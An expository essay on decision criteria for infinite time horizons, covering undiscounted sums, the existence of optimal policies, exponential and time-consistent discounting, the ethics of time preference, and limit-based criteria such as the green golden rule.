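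The order of summation can also matter when every history has a finite total. In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes $n$ flips, the player receives $2^n/n$ when $n$ is odd and loses that amount when $n$ is even. The probability of taking $n$ flips is $1/2^n$, so the contributions to the expected utility are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Each history has only one payment, but the sum over histories is conditionally convergent, so rearranging its terms can change its value.

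If there is one flip a day, with payment immediately afterwards, Lauwers and Vallentyne add the contributions in order of time and value the game at ln 2. If all the flips take place within an hour, each interval half as long as the last, and payment comes at a fixed time later, time provides no order. They then treat each outcome as a point with a probability and a payoff, and add the contributions of the outcomes in expanding regions that must be symmetrical and have no gaps. Every such expansion also gives ln 2.

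This method doesn't always give a single value. A variant of the game splits each positive payoff into many less probable payoffs of nearly the same size. Adding outcomes by size of payoff still gives ln 2, but adding the more probable ones first counts the gains later and gives half of ln 2. Both procedures satisfy the method's rules, so the value is indeterminate between at least these two numbers.

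The stream 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on has no sum even when its terms are added in time order. Lauwers and Vallentyne's more general theory uses *cluster points*, numbers that the partial sums keep coming arbitrarily close to, which here are 0 and 1. The commenter who raised this series in the discussion with Goetz thought a theory of "fuzzy convergence" might be possible if the terms have one right order, but doubted that it would support a usable decision theory.

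### Ties at infinity

Even when every sum exists, streams with infinite totals tie, as Q and R do.

Uncertainty can produce the same tie even when no history has an infinite total. Take the job that pays 1 per step and lasts more than $n$ steps with probability $1/(n+1)$, and an identical job that pays an extra 10 on the first day. The second pays 10 more however long the jobs last, but both expected totals are infinite, so the undiscounted sum ranks them as equal.

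Ross describes a decision problem in which an agent can create such a tie through its own choices. At step $n$ it may go on waiting, or stop and receive 1 at each of the next $n$ steps. Stopping at a fixed step $n$ is worth $n$. The agent can also randomise so that it is still waiting after $n$ steps with probability $1/(n+1)$. It is then certain to stop and receive a finite total, but its expected total is infinite. Many such rules have an infinite expected total, so they all tie.

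### No best time to act

An agent can also lack a best policy when every total is finite. Wyeth and Hutter consider an agent that receives a single undiscounted reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the first step at which it takes a certain action. The reward is 0.5 for acting at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. If the agent never acts, it gets nothing. It should therefore act at some point, but whichever step it chooses, acting one step later would give a larger reward.

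The example is much older than their paper. Ross credits Strauch with a version in which an agent in state $i$ can accept $1 - 1/i$ or move on to state $i+1$. Ross uses it to show how Strauch's recipe fails in the positive case. The best total $V$ is 1 in every state. Accepting gives less than 1, while moving on gives nothing now but leaves $V$ at 1, so an agent that follows the recipe moves on forever and receives 0.

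None of the difficulties with infinite or order-dependent sums arises here. Each history has at most one nonzero term and a utility between 0 and 1, and every policy has an expected utility. The agent's ranking of policies also obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, which require consistent rankings but don't guarantee that an infinite set of options has a best member. Someone who prefers larger numbers, for example, ranks them consistently but has no largest number to choose. So the example shows that a coherent ranking can leave the agent without a best option, not that the undiscounted sum is incoherent.

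To guarantee an optimal policy, Wyeth and Hutter require the history utility to be *continuous*. Write $h_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ steps of a history $h$, and let $h'$ range over all the histories that begin in that way. Then $U$ is continuous if, for every $h$,

$$U(h) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \inf_{h' \sqsupseteq h_{1:n}} U(h') = \lim_{n\to\infty} \sup_{h' \sqsupseteq h_{1:n}} U(h').$$

This condition requires the utilities of the worst and best possible continuations of a history to approach the history's actual utility as more of it becomes fixed. The waiting example violates this only at the history in which the agent never acts, which has utility 0. However long the agent has waited, it could still act and get almost 1, so the utility of the best continuation never approaches 0.

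Wyeth and Hutter derive the existence of an optimal policy from continuity and the compactness of the space of histories, which holds because there are finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step. The argument can go as follows:

1. Take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the highest possible level.
2. There are finitely many first actions, so infinitely many of these policies share one. Among those, infinitely many also agree on what to do after every possible first perception. We can continue in this way for every later step.
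3. Combine these shared choices into a single policy. For every $n$, it agrees with infinitely many of the good policies on the first $n$ steps.
4. By continuity and compactness, what happens after step $n$ can change utility by at most some amount that shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows. The combined policy must therefore reach the highest level.

In the waiting example, we could start with the policies "act at step 1", "act at step 2" and so on. At any given step, all but finitely many of these policies are still waiting, so the combined policy never acts. Steps 1 to 3 of the argument work, but step 4 fails, and the agent gets 0 instead of 1.

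Lauwers and Vallentyne describe a similar jump with infinite totals. They start with the stream 1, 1, 1, 1, ..., change it to 0, 3, 1, 1, ..., then to 0, 0, 5, 1, ..., and so on. Each change moves the accumulated utility one step later and adds 1, which they count as an improvement. But after infinitely many changes, only zeros remain. They conclude that infinitely many improvements need not make an option better.

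Continuity is sufficient for an optimal policy, but not necessary. If acting first at step $t$ gave utility $1 + 1/t$, utility would still jump at the history where the agent never acts, but acting at once would be optimal. The negative case, where every stage utility is zero or below, needs only the half of continuity that rules out a sudden drop in the limit. In that case, the partial sum after $n$ steps is an upper limit on the total of every continuation. If a total of at least $c$ remains achievable after every step of a history, then every partial sum is at least $c$, and so is the history's actual total. This also explains why Strauch could guarantee an optimal policy and Blackwell couldn't.

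### Is a nearly optimal policy enough?

One could reply that nobody needs the best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent that acts at step 1,000 gets 0.999, and no policy can beat that by more than 0.001. A policy is called *ε-optimal* if it comes within a small number ε of the best total. Tanaka, Hoshino and Kuroiwa (1995), in *On an ε-Optimal Policy of Discrete Time Stochastic Control Processes*, note that an optimal policy may not exist under weak conditions, and study ε-optimal ones.

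Accepting a total close to the best one is reasonable whenever the best total is finite, but the agent then needs something besides the sum, because its utilities don't determine how close is close enough. It also has to stick to its plan. If it plans to act at step 1,000, it must do so even though waiting until step 1,001 would still be better. An agent that reconsiders at every step and always prefers the higher total will never act.

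A nearly optimal policy may also need memory. Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, a summary of Blackwell's and related work, describes an example of Blackwell's that amounts to the following game. In round $n$, the player can cash in for a total of $2^n - 1$, or continue. Continuing gives an even chance of reaching the next round and an even chance of losing everything. Continuing for $k$ more rounds before cashing in has an expected total of

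$$\frac{2^{n+k} - 1}{2^k} = 2^n - \frac{1}{2^k}.$$

Continuing longer before cashing in is again better, and the total from round $n$ approaches $2^n$ but never reaches it. A stationary policy makes the same choice whenever it is in a given round, wherever it started. If it never cashes in, it gets 0. If it cashes in at round $m$, it gets 1 less than the limit when it starts from that round. So no stationary policy comes within 1/2 of the limit from every starting round. A player who remembers the starting round can, by continuing for two rounds and then cashing in.

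The shortfall is much less serious as a fraction of the best total. One stationary policy is to continue until round 10 and then cash in, or to cash in immediately if the game starts later. It gets at least 99.9 per cent of the best total from every round. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, proved a general result of this kind for the positive case. For any fraction below 1 and any probability distribution over starting states, some stationary policy achieves at least that fraction of the best total with probability 1. Peerzada reports a theorem by Donald Ornstein that gives the same guarantee for every starting state, provided there are countably many states and the best totals are finite.

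If the best total is infinite, however, no policy with a finite total is close to optimal. Ross gives an example that works like a series of trips away from home. The agent earns 1 each time it gets back, and the return is safer if it goes farther before turning round. Suppose a return from $n$ steps out fails with probability $1/(n+1)^2$, and after one failure the agent earns nothing more. If it always turns round at 9 steps, each trip fails with probability 1/100, and the expected number of successful returns is 99. Always turning round farther out raises that number, but every stationary policy, even a randomised one, has a finite expected total.

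The agent can do better by becoming more careful. If it goes 1 step out on the first trip, 2 on the second and so on, the probability that it always gets back is

$$\frac34 \cdot \frac89 \cdot \frac{15}{16} \cdots = \frac12.$$

One policy has an even chance of earning 1 infinitely often. Another, which starts with a trip of 100 steps and goes one step farther each time, has about a 99 per cent chance of success. The undiscounted sum ranks the two policies as equal because both have an infinite expected total.

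## What does discounting repair, and what does it cost?

Discounting makes both policies' expected totals finite in Ross's last example, so it can break the tie between them. It also makes expected totals finite in any problem whose stage utilities all lie between $-M$ and $M$, because the discounted sum stays within the earlier bound of $M/(1-\delta)$. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this bound for the expected value of every stationary policy. It also holds for other policies, because an average of numbers within the bound is also within it.

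By the same calculation, everything from step $n$ onwards is worth at most $\delta^n M/(1-\delta)$, which shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows, so the discounted sum is continuous in Wyeth and Hutter's sense.

Discounting also makes the zero point of stage utility irrelevant, since adding $b$ to every stage adds the same $b/(1-\delta)$ to the value of every policy.

### Why a best policy exists

With discounting, the optimality equation becomes

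$$V(i) = \max_a \Big[ R(i,a) + \delta \sum_j P_{ij}(a)\, V(j) \Big].$$

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that an optimal policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Guess a value for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side, and use the results as new guesses.
2. If two sets of guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, the new ones differ by at most $\delta d$. The immediate rewards are the same in both calculations, the expected value of the next state differs by at most $d$, and the factor $\delta$ shrinks that difference. Taking the best action can't enlarge it again.
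3. Repeating the calculation therefore brings all guesses together. They approach a single $V$, which is the only solution of the equation.
4. An agent that always takes an action attaining the maximum has an expected total of exactly $V$.
5. Let a rival policy run for $n$ steps, using its memory of the past however it likes, and then add $\delta^n V$ for the state it has reached. By the equation, this comes to at most $V$ for the starting state. As $n$ grows, the added term vanishes, so the rival's whole total is at most $V$ as well.

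A *contraction* is a calculation that brings any two guesses closer by a fixed proportion. The resulting policy is stationary, needs no randomisation, and is best from every starting state.

In Ross's counterexample for the negative case, the agent can stay for 0 or move for −1. Without discounting, the equation is $V = \max(V, -1)$. Both 0 and −1 solve it, so the bad policy of always moving, which has value −1, passed the test. With $\delta = 0.9$, the equation becomes $V = \max(0.9V, -1)$, and 0 is the only solution. The value −1 now fails because staying for one step and then moving yields −0.9, which is better.

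Discounting also gives the agent in Wyeth and Hutter's waiting example a best time to act. With $\delta = 0.9$, it acts at step 4 for a reward of 0.75, because the reward of 0.8 at step 5 is worth only $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ at step 4.

Even with discounting, an agent with infinitely many actions may have no best one. For example, an agent that can name any number $k$ and immediately receive $1 - 1/k$ has no best choice at any discount factor, but it can get close to the supremum. The proof in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) uses a stationary policy that falls short by at most $\varepsilon(1-\delta)$ at each step, so the discounted shortfalls add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

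All of this depends on $\delta$, and so do the agent's choices. The agent picks stream P (10 at once) over stream Q (1 per step from time 100 onwards) if $\delta$ is below about 0.983, and Q if it is above. At any fixed $\delta$, an agent will turn down a permanent benefit for a small immediate one if the permanent one starts late enough. If $\delta$ is closer to 1, the permanent benefit can start later before the agent turns it down, but solving the problem takes more computation. Cutting the error in the guesses to a tenth takes about 22 rounds at $\delta = 0.9$ and about 2,300 at $\delta = 0.999$.

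### Discounting as a chance of ending

Suppose a process has a constant chance $h$ of ending after each step, whatever the agent does, and nothing that happens afterwards has any value. The chance that step $t$ takes place is then $(1-h)^t$. An agent that doesn't discount at all has an expected total of

$$u_0 + (1-h)\,u_1 + (1-h)^2 u_2 + \dots,$$

which is the discounted sum with $\delta = 1 - h$. In this setting, the two quantities Goetz allowed are the same quantity. The agent's history utility is the plain sum, and the weights come from its probabilities. Its choices alone can't reveal whether it cares less about later steps or just doubts that it will reach them.

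*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) prefers this reading to the common one, on which discounting only keeps the sum finite. Its example is an industrial process that takes one step per hour and has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. The chance that it ends at any given step is then about two in a million, so $\delta$ is about 0.999998, much closer to 1 than the 0.9 of textbook examples.

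According to Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, the economist Nicholas Stern similarly discounted future well-being only for the risk of human extinction, which he assumed to be 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, well-being keeps about 90 per cent of its weight if it is a century away and 37 per cent if it is a thousand years away.

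*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that the equivalence fails if the agent can affect the chance of ending. Suppose a cautious policy earns 1 per step with a 1 per cent chance of ending after each step, and a reckless one earns 1.5 with a 2 per cent chance. Their expected totals are 100 and 75. A modeller who used $\delta = 0.99$ for both would value them at 100 and 150 and wrongly recommend the reckless one. Beard and Kaczmarek make the same restriction for extinction. The discount rate should cover only the background risk, and any risk that depends on the choice has to be counted separately.

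The agent may also not know how large the chance of ending is, and then discounting need not be exponential, even if it only accounts for that chance. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that certain beliefs about a constant but unknown risk lead to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which the weights fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If the chance of ending is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent per step, the agent gives the next step a weight of 0.945. But if the process is still running after 50 steps, the risk is almost certainly 1 per cent, so each further step keeps about 99 per cent of the weight of the one before.

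### The case for exponential discounting

In 1937, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed discounting at a constant rate, and he explicitly denied that his model had any ethical significance. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender traces the model's later authority to a 1955 argument by Robert Strotz.

Callender illustrates it with a choice between \$100 now and \$110 in a week. Someone who halves the value of anything a week or more away, but doesn't discount it further, takes the \$100 because \$110 in a week is worth only \$55 to her. If both payments are delayed by a week, she compares \$50 with \$55 and prefers to wait for the larger payment. But once that week has passed, she faces the original choice and wants the \$100.

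Someone could exploit this. She would pay \$1 to exchange a promise of \$100 in one week for \$110 in two, and a week later she would pay another \$1 to change back. An exponential discounter who halves values every week compares \$100 with \$55, or \$50 with \$27.50, and takes the smaller payment each time. Strotz's theorem is that only exponential discounting rules out such reversals. (It includes not discounting at all, which is discounting at a constant rate of zero.)

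In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans argued from axioms about how an agent ranks endless streams at a single time. The important axiom here is *stationarity*. If two streams begin with the same stage, deleting that stage from both and moving the rest one step earlier must not change which stream is better.

To see why this leads to exponential weights, suppose further axioms have already established that the agent ranks streams by a weighted sum $w_0u_0 + w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots$. For streams with the same first stage, only the weights $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ matter. After the deletion, the weights $w_0, w_1, w_2, \dots$ apply to the same stages. The two lists give the same ranking only if they are proportional, so for some fixed $c$

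$$w_{t+1} = c\,w_t \quad\text{for every } t, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad w_t = w_0 c^t.$$

The number $c$ must also be below 1 if every bounded stream is to have a finite value.

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out that stationarity has little appeal by itself as a requirement of reason. Someone who dislikes eating fish twice in a row might prefer fish, vegetables, fish to vegetables, fish, vegetables. Adding an evening of fish to the start of both menus might reverse her preference, because the first menu would then have fish twice in a row, and this reversal isn't obviously irrational.

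Nor does a violation of stationarity amount to a change of mind, because stationarity concerns preferences at one time only. The paper separates three conditions on a choice between two dated rewards. Each says that the preference stays the same under a different shift:

| Condition | Dates of the two rewards | Date of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | both later by the same amount | unchanged |
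| Invariance | both later by the same amount | later by that amount too |
| Consistency | unchanged | later |

Only someone who violates consistency reverses a preference. Any two of the conditions imply the third, so an agent who violates stationarity but satisfies invariance will reverse a preference. Callender's chooser could instead stick to her plan and wait for the \$110. She would then violate invariance, because she would refuse to wait a week for an extra \$10 this week but agree to next week. According to the paper, experiments that asked people twice found that a substantial number violate invariance.

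### Weights fixed to dates

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, turned this point into a theorem a few weeks after Goetz's exchange with his commenters. They let the agent use a new list of weights at each time. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that the agent at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. The agent is *time-consistent* if, in every environment, its weights at different times recommend the same actions. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

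$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad\text{for all } t \ge k.$$

The agent may rescale its original weights as time passes, since this doesn't affect which policy has the highest total, but it can't change their proportions. If the proportion between the weights on two dates did change, someone could offer the agent a choice between a reward on one date and a reward on the other, sized so that it would prefer one under the old weights and the other under the new.

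The theorem doesn't restrict the shape of the original list of weights. An agent could give step $t$ a weight of $1/t^2$ and never change those weights. At step 1, it cares a quarter as much about the next step as about the present one, and at step 100 it cares 98 per cent as much. It never abandons a plan, but it becomes more patient with age, as Lattimore and Hutter say people do.

The agent may change its plans if it restarts its list, so that at step 100 it again gives weights of 1, 1/4 and 1/9 to the present step and the next two. Lattimore and Hutter call such weights *sliding*. At step 1, a sliding list $w_0, w_1, w_2, \dots$ gives steps 2, 3 and 4 the weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$. At step 2, it gives them $w_0, w_1, w_2$. By the theorem, these two sets of weights must be proportional for the agent to always keep its plans, which gives the same equation as stationarity did. Exponential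 weights are therefore the only ones that an agent can restart at every step without ever changing its plans.

Goetz overlooked this condition when he ruled out every other pattern as inconsistent. A commenter on his post *Rationalists don't care about the future* objected that the proof covers only agents that keep re-indexing their weights to the present, and asked why an agent that could redesign itself should keep doing so. The objection is correct, and researchers use the wider class of weights. For example, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results to time-consistent weights that fall faster than exponentially.

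The agent that is unsure about its risk of ending is also time-consistent, even though its weights are hyperbolic. If $S(t)$ is the probability it originally gave to reaching step $t$, then on reaching step $k$ it updates that probability to $S(t)/S(k)$. This multiplies all the remaining weights by the same number, as the theorem requires. The agent would reverse its preferences only if it failed to update on its survival and started again from its original beliefs.

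With other weights, restarting can make an agent lose a lot of reward. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect only one reward, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. It cares only about the current step and the next one. At step 1 it plans to collect 2/3 at step 2, but at step 2 it prefers to wait for 3/4. It keeps delaying in this way and never collects anything. An exponential discounter with $\delta = 0.9$ collects 3/4 at step 3.

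An agent that knows it will change its mind can do better by treating its later selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter show that there is always a policy from which no single self would want to deviate. The example has two such policies: be ready to collect at every odd step, or at every even step. The first self prefers the even-step policy because it leads to 2/3 instead of 1/2. But the theory gives no general method for the selves to settle on one policy, and Lattimore and Hutter take this as another reason to avoid inconsistent weights.

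### Is it wrong to care less about later times?

Frank Ramsey, who founded the economic theory of saving in 1928, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, compares it to racial discrimination. If harm loses 5 per cent of its importance each year, he argues, then torturing one person today is as bad as torturing 168 people a century from now.

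Both objections are to a *pure* time preference, which means caring less about well-being itself because it comes later. Economists have other reasons to discount money and goods. In the formula that Beard and Kaczmarek trace to Ramsey's work, the discount rate for consumption is

$$r = \rho + \eta g,$$

where $\rho$ is the pure time preference, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption, and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With 2 per cent growth and $\eta = 1.5$, an economist discounts consumption at 3 per cent a year even if $\rho = 0$.

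In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene distinguishes three camps. *Time neutralists* think it irrational to prefer one cookie now to two tomorrow just because it comes sooner. *Social scientists* allow this preference as long as the discounting is exponential. *Permissivists* allow any pattern of discounting, including those that lead to preference reversals. Greene is a neutralist but thinks the arguments of Callender, a permissivist, succeed against the social scientists. Greene asks why one person must always discount at the same rate if different people may discount at different rates.

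Philosophers disagree about whether discounting is arbitrary, as neutralists claim. Greene reports Callender's reply that pure time preferences don't exist, because waiting always brings other changes, such as getting older, so time alone never makes the difference. Greene answers that a preference can be arbitrary even if nearness is only one of its grounds. This seems right, since an employer's decision can be biased even if the employer also had some good reasons for it. But Greene's answer leaves open whether nearness is a bad reason.

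*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* uses neutrality to argue for exponential discounting. It distinguishes an event's position relative to the present from its position on the calendar. An agent's preferences are consistent if they don't depend on where the present is, and invariant if they don't change when the whole situation moves along the calendar. Together these conditions imply stationarity. But an agent can meet both and still care which of two events comes first, which is what Greene's neutralists object to. They could accept the derivation and add that the constant discount rate has to be zero.

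Weights fixed to dates can seem arbitrary even though they don't make an agent change its mind as time passes. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, imagines Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays so much that he would choose an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday over one with anaesthetic on a Monday. Garfield feels the same about past and future Mondays, so he never changes his mind as time passes. He seems irrational, but Podgorski finds it hard to say why. The usual complaint is that Garfield has no reason to mind pain more on a Monday. On Podgorski's view, however, Garfield's preferences can lack justification without contradicting one another. The same is true of an agent that weights step $t$ by $1/t^2$. If coherence means only obeying the expected utility axioms, the charge of arbitrariness doesn't show that discounting is incoherent.

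Some philosophers think discounting can be justified. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that people in the present have weaker duties towards later well-being, partly because later generations will probably be richer, and partly because special obligations weaken as relationships grow more distant. They don't claim that later well-being is worth less in itself. They also report Andreas Mogensen's view that a generation may care more about its children than about remote descendants, though he concedes that this depends on distance in the family tree, not in time. These considerations may support some discounting, but it would be a coincidence if they all reduced the weight of later well-being by the same proportion every year.

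Another defence is that a person may care less about their own future because there will be less of them around to enjoy it. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this the best justification available, but argues that its standard version supports only an exploitable form of discounting.

Refusing to discount also causes a problem. Beard and Kaczmarek describe someone who doesn't mind when she benefits from her resources, in a world where unused resources keep growing. She can always gain more by waiting a little longer, so she keeps getting richer but lives in poverty because she never spends anything. This is the waiting example again. In Ramsey's theory, saving everything is no longer best because extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer.

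### Goetz's galaxy

Goetz thought exponential discounting had a drastic consequence, which he tried to demonstrate with a calculation. Colonists spread from the centre of the Milky Way at the speed of light, and utility at each moment is proportional to the number of stars they have reached. After $t$ years that is about $120t^2$, because the galaxy is roughly a flat disc. Goetz took his discount rate from the stock market, where investments double about every ten years, so he halved the value of utility for every ten years of delay. Leaving out the constant 120, the discounted total is

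$$\int_0^\infty t^2\, 2^{-t/10}\,dt = \frac{2}{a^3} \approx 6006, \qquad a = \frac{\ln 2}{10}.$$

The post gives 5805 as the part that falls in the first ten years, and concludes that only 3.3 per cent comes later. In fact, 5805 is the part *after* year 10. The share that comes before year $T$ is $1 - e^{-aT}\left(1 + aT + \tfrac12 (aT)^2\right)$, which gives:

| Year | Share of the total before it | Share after it |
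|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| 50 | 67.3% | 32.7% |
| 100 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 200 | 99.99% | 0.01% |

The commenter Dreaded_Anomaly gave Goetz the correct figures, which he had checked with several programs, but Goetz didn't accept them. Goetz argued that with a halving time of ten years, about half of the total should come in the first ten. That would be true if utility were constant, but here it grows with the square of time. The number of stars grows faster than the weights shrink until about year 29, so the first decade contributes very little.

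Goetz's qualitative point still holds, but on a longer timescale. By year 100, when 97 per cent of the discounted value has arrived, the colonists have reached about 1.2 million of the galaxy's 100 billion stars. An agent with these preferences would hardly mind if everything ended after 200 years. As long as growth is roughly quadratic, 97 per cent of the value arrives within ten halving times, whatever the halving time is. With a halving time of 1,000 years instead of ten, the agent would care about roughly the next 10,000 years.

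The conclusion therefore depends on the rate, and Goetz defended his rate by saying that the world's investors had jointly computed it. Several commenters doubted that market returns measure how much anyone discounts utility. One commenter compared two kinds of investor. The first cares less about later benefits, at a rate that happens to match the market's. The second wants money only for something she can buy in the distant future, and prefers early payments because she can invest them.

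Suppose the second investor cares only about her wealth in 100 years, and her investments double every ten years. A payment of 1 now will grow to 1,024 by then, and so will a payment of 2 in ten years. She is indifferent between them, just like someone who halves the value of utility every ten years, even though she gives no weight to anything before then. Nobody could tell the two investors apart by watching their trades over the next few years.

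The two investors' choices would differ if growth slowed. The second investor would favour early payments less, because investing them would earn less. Goetz assumes that growth will slow, since the speed of light prevents the colonists from expanding exponentially. Another commenter noticed this and concluded that a case for discounting based on interest rates doesn't apply to the future Goetz described.

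## Can the limit serve as a decision criterion?

An investor who cares only about her eventual wealth looks at the level her wealth approaches. She doesn't add up the amounts she owns in successive years, since that would count the same money many times. But her eventual wealth is also a sum, because it equals what she starts with, plus everything she gains, minus everything she loses. Present gains and losses therefore count towards it, contrary to Goetz's objection that an agent using the limit would ignore the present.

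### Levels and changes

Let $V_t$ be the value of the situation that an agent has reached at time $t$. If we add the changes in value up to time $T$ to the starting value, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $V_T$. Letting $T$ grow gives

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} V_t = V_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (V_{t+1} - V_t),$$

where either both sides exist or neither does. Suppose the investor starts with 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5 and so on. Her wealth approaches 200. The undiscounted sum of her wealth levels is infinite, but the undiscounted sum of her gains is 100, which ranks her plans correctly.

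The conversion also works in reverse. An undiscounted sum is by definition the limit of its partial sums, so if we take the changes in the old stage utilities as new stage utilities, counting the first as a change from 0, their sum is the limit of the old ones. Anyone who accepts the undiscounted sum regardless of what the stage utilities measure therefore has to accept the limit criterion too. For example, stream P rises by 10 at time 0 and falls by 10 at time 1, for a total of 0. Stream Q rises by 1 at time 100 and never changes again, for a total of 1. These totals are the limits of P and Q.

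The two criteria can still disagree about the same numbers. If P is the amount of money someone has, the fall from 10 to 0 undoes the earlier gain, but if P is how pleasant each day is, the fall doesn't undo the pleasant first day. We need to know what the numbers measure before we can say whether to add them up or take their limit.

An exponential discounter can avoid this question. With $u_{-1} = 0$ and bounded stage utilities,

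$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t (u_t - u_{t-1}) = (1-\delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t u_t,$$

so discounting the changes ranks streams in the same way as discounting the levels. If the stage utilities converge, the right-hand side also approaches their limit as $\delta$ approaches 1. For Q it is $\delta^{100}$, which is about 0.00003 at $\delta = 0.9$, 0.90 at 0.999 and 0.99 at 0.9999. For P it is $10(1-\delta)$, which falls from 1 to 0.01 and then 0.001.

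### Gambling for a final fortune

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage used levels as the basis for a general theory of gambling. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Mayr and Munday, 2022) traces the practice of judging a strategy by a stream's *upper limit* back to this theory. The upper limit is the highest level that the stream keeps returning to, or keeps coming arbitrarily close to, however long one waits. If the stream converges, its upper limit is its ordinary limit.

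Suppose a gambler has a fortune of 1/4 and wants to reach 1. Her utility is 1 once she reaches it and 0 otherwise, and she wins each even-money bet with probability 0.4. Dubins and Savage showed that in a casino like this she should use "bold play". *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* describes this strategy as staking the smaller of $f$ and $1-f$, where $f$ is her current fortune, so she bets either everything she has or just enough to reach the target. From 1/4 she needs to win twice in a row, so she succeeds with probability 0.16. If she instead stakes 1/4 every time until she reaches 1 or goes broke, she succeeds with probability about 0.12.

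A successful gambler's utilities are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on. Their undiscounted sum is infinite, so any strategy with some chance of success has an infinite expected sum, and bold play ties with the worse strategy. The expected limit is the probability of success, which is what the gambler wants to maximize. Ross used the undiscounted sum to solve a similar problem by giving the gambler a reward of 1 only once, on reaching the target. That reward is the change in the gambler's utility, so the two methods are equivalent by the identity above.

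A criterion based on limits can also have an optimal strategy. Mayr and Munday note that problems with finitely many states and transitions always have an optimal strategy for upper and lower limits, and that it can be stationary and need not randomise. Discounting gives the same guarantee. With infinitely many states, an optimal strategy may not exist. But Mayr and Munday prove that if one exists for the expected upper limit, there is also an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state, though it may randomise.

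They also study agents that maximize the probability that the upper limit is at least 0. The stream −1/2, −1/3, −1/4 and so on counts as a success for such an agent because it approaches 0, even though every reward is negative and the undiscounted sum is minus infinity.

### The highest level that can last

Economists have used the limit to describe what a society should aim for in the long run. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1993), in *Sustainable Growth and the Green Golden Rule*, consider a society that values both consumption and its natural environment. Consumption depletes the environment, which regrows at a rate that depends on how much of it is left. They define the *green golden rule* as the combination of consumption and environment that gives the highest utility the society can maintain forever.

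In their simplest model, people consume the natural resource itself. A stock of size $A$ regrows by $rA(1 - A/K)$ per year, where $r$ is the growth rate of a very small stock and $K$ is the largest stock that the environment can support. Yearly utility is $\ln C + \gamma \ln A$, where $C$ is consumption and $\gamma$ is the importance of the stock itself. Consumption is sustainable when it equals regrowth. For $r = 0.1$, $K = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$, the model gives these long-run levels:

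| | Stock | Consumption per year | Utility per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green golden rule | 66.7 | 2.22 | 5.00 |
| Discounting at 5 per cent a year | 50 | 2.50 | 4.83 |

People consume more under the discounting plan, but they have a poorer environment and lower utility. To reach the higher level of utility, a society with a stock of 50 would have to consume less for a while so that the stock could grow. A planner who discounts at 5 per cent does not think the later gain justifies this sacrifice. As the discount rate falls to zero, the planner's long-run stock rises to the green golden rule level.

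The green golden rule doesn't specify how to reach this state. Beltratti and colleagues acknowledge that many paths lead there, some of them inefficient. A society could save moderately for a few decades, or it could first spend a thousand years in unnecessary poverty. The limit criterion ranks the two plans as equal if they lead to the same long-run level of utility.

Because the limit gives the early years no weight, it has the advantage of allowing a poor society to save and grow. A planner who cares only about the worst-off generation may instead keep that society poor forever, because saving would make the first generation even worse off.

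The same indifference lets an agent delay without penalty. Suppose an agent receives nothing until it presses a button, and 1 at every step afterwards. Pressing at once and pressing after a million steps both have a limit of 1, so both are optimal, and the criterion gives the agent no reason to press sooner. If the agent reasons this way at every step, it may never press, and the limit is then 0.

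### Dictatorships of the present and the future

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, objects both to discounting and to criteria that depend only on the long run. Against discounting, she claims that the world's output 200 years from now, discounted at 5 per cent a year, is worth a few hundred thousand dollars today, about as much as an apartment. This figure is too low. Discounting over that period divides a value by about 17,000, and the world's yearly output was more than 20 trillion dollars at the time, so the result is over a billion dollars. That is still very small compared with a year of the world's output.

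Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, defines the two faults exactly and gives axioms that prohibit both. The definitions apply to streams whose stage utilities all lie between 0 and 1. A ranking is a *dictatorship of the present* if, whenever it puts one stream above another, there is some time such that no changes to the streams after that time would affect their order. It is a *dictatorship of the future* if, whenever it puts one stream above another, no changes to any finite beginning of the streams would affect their order.

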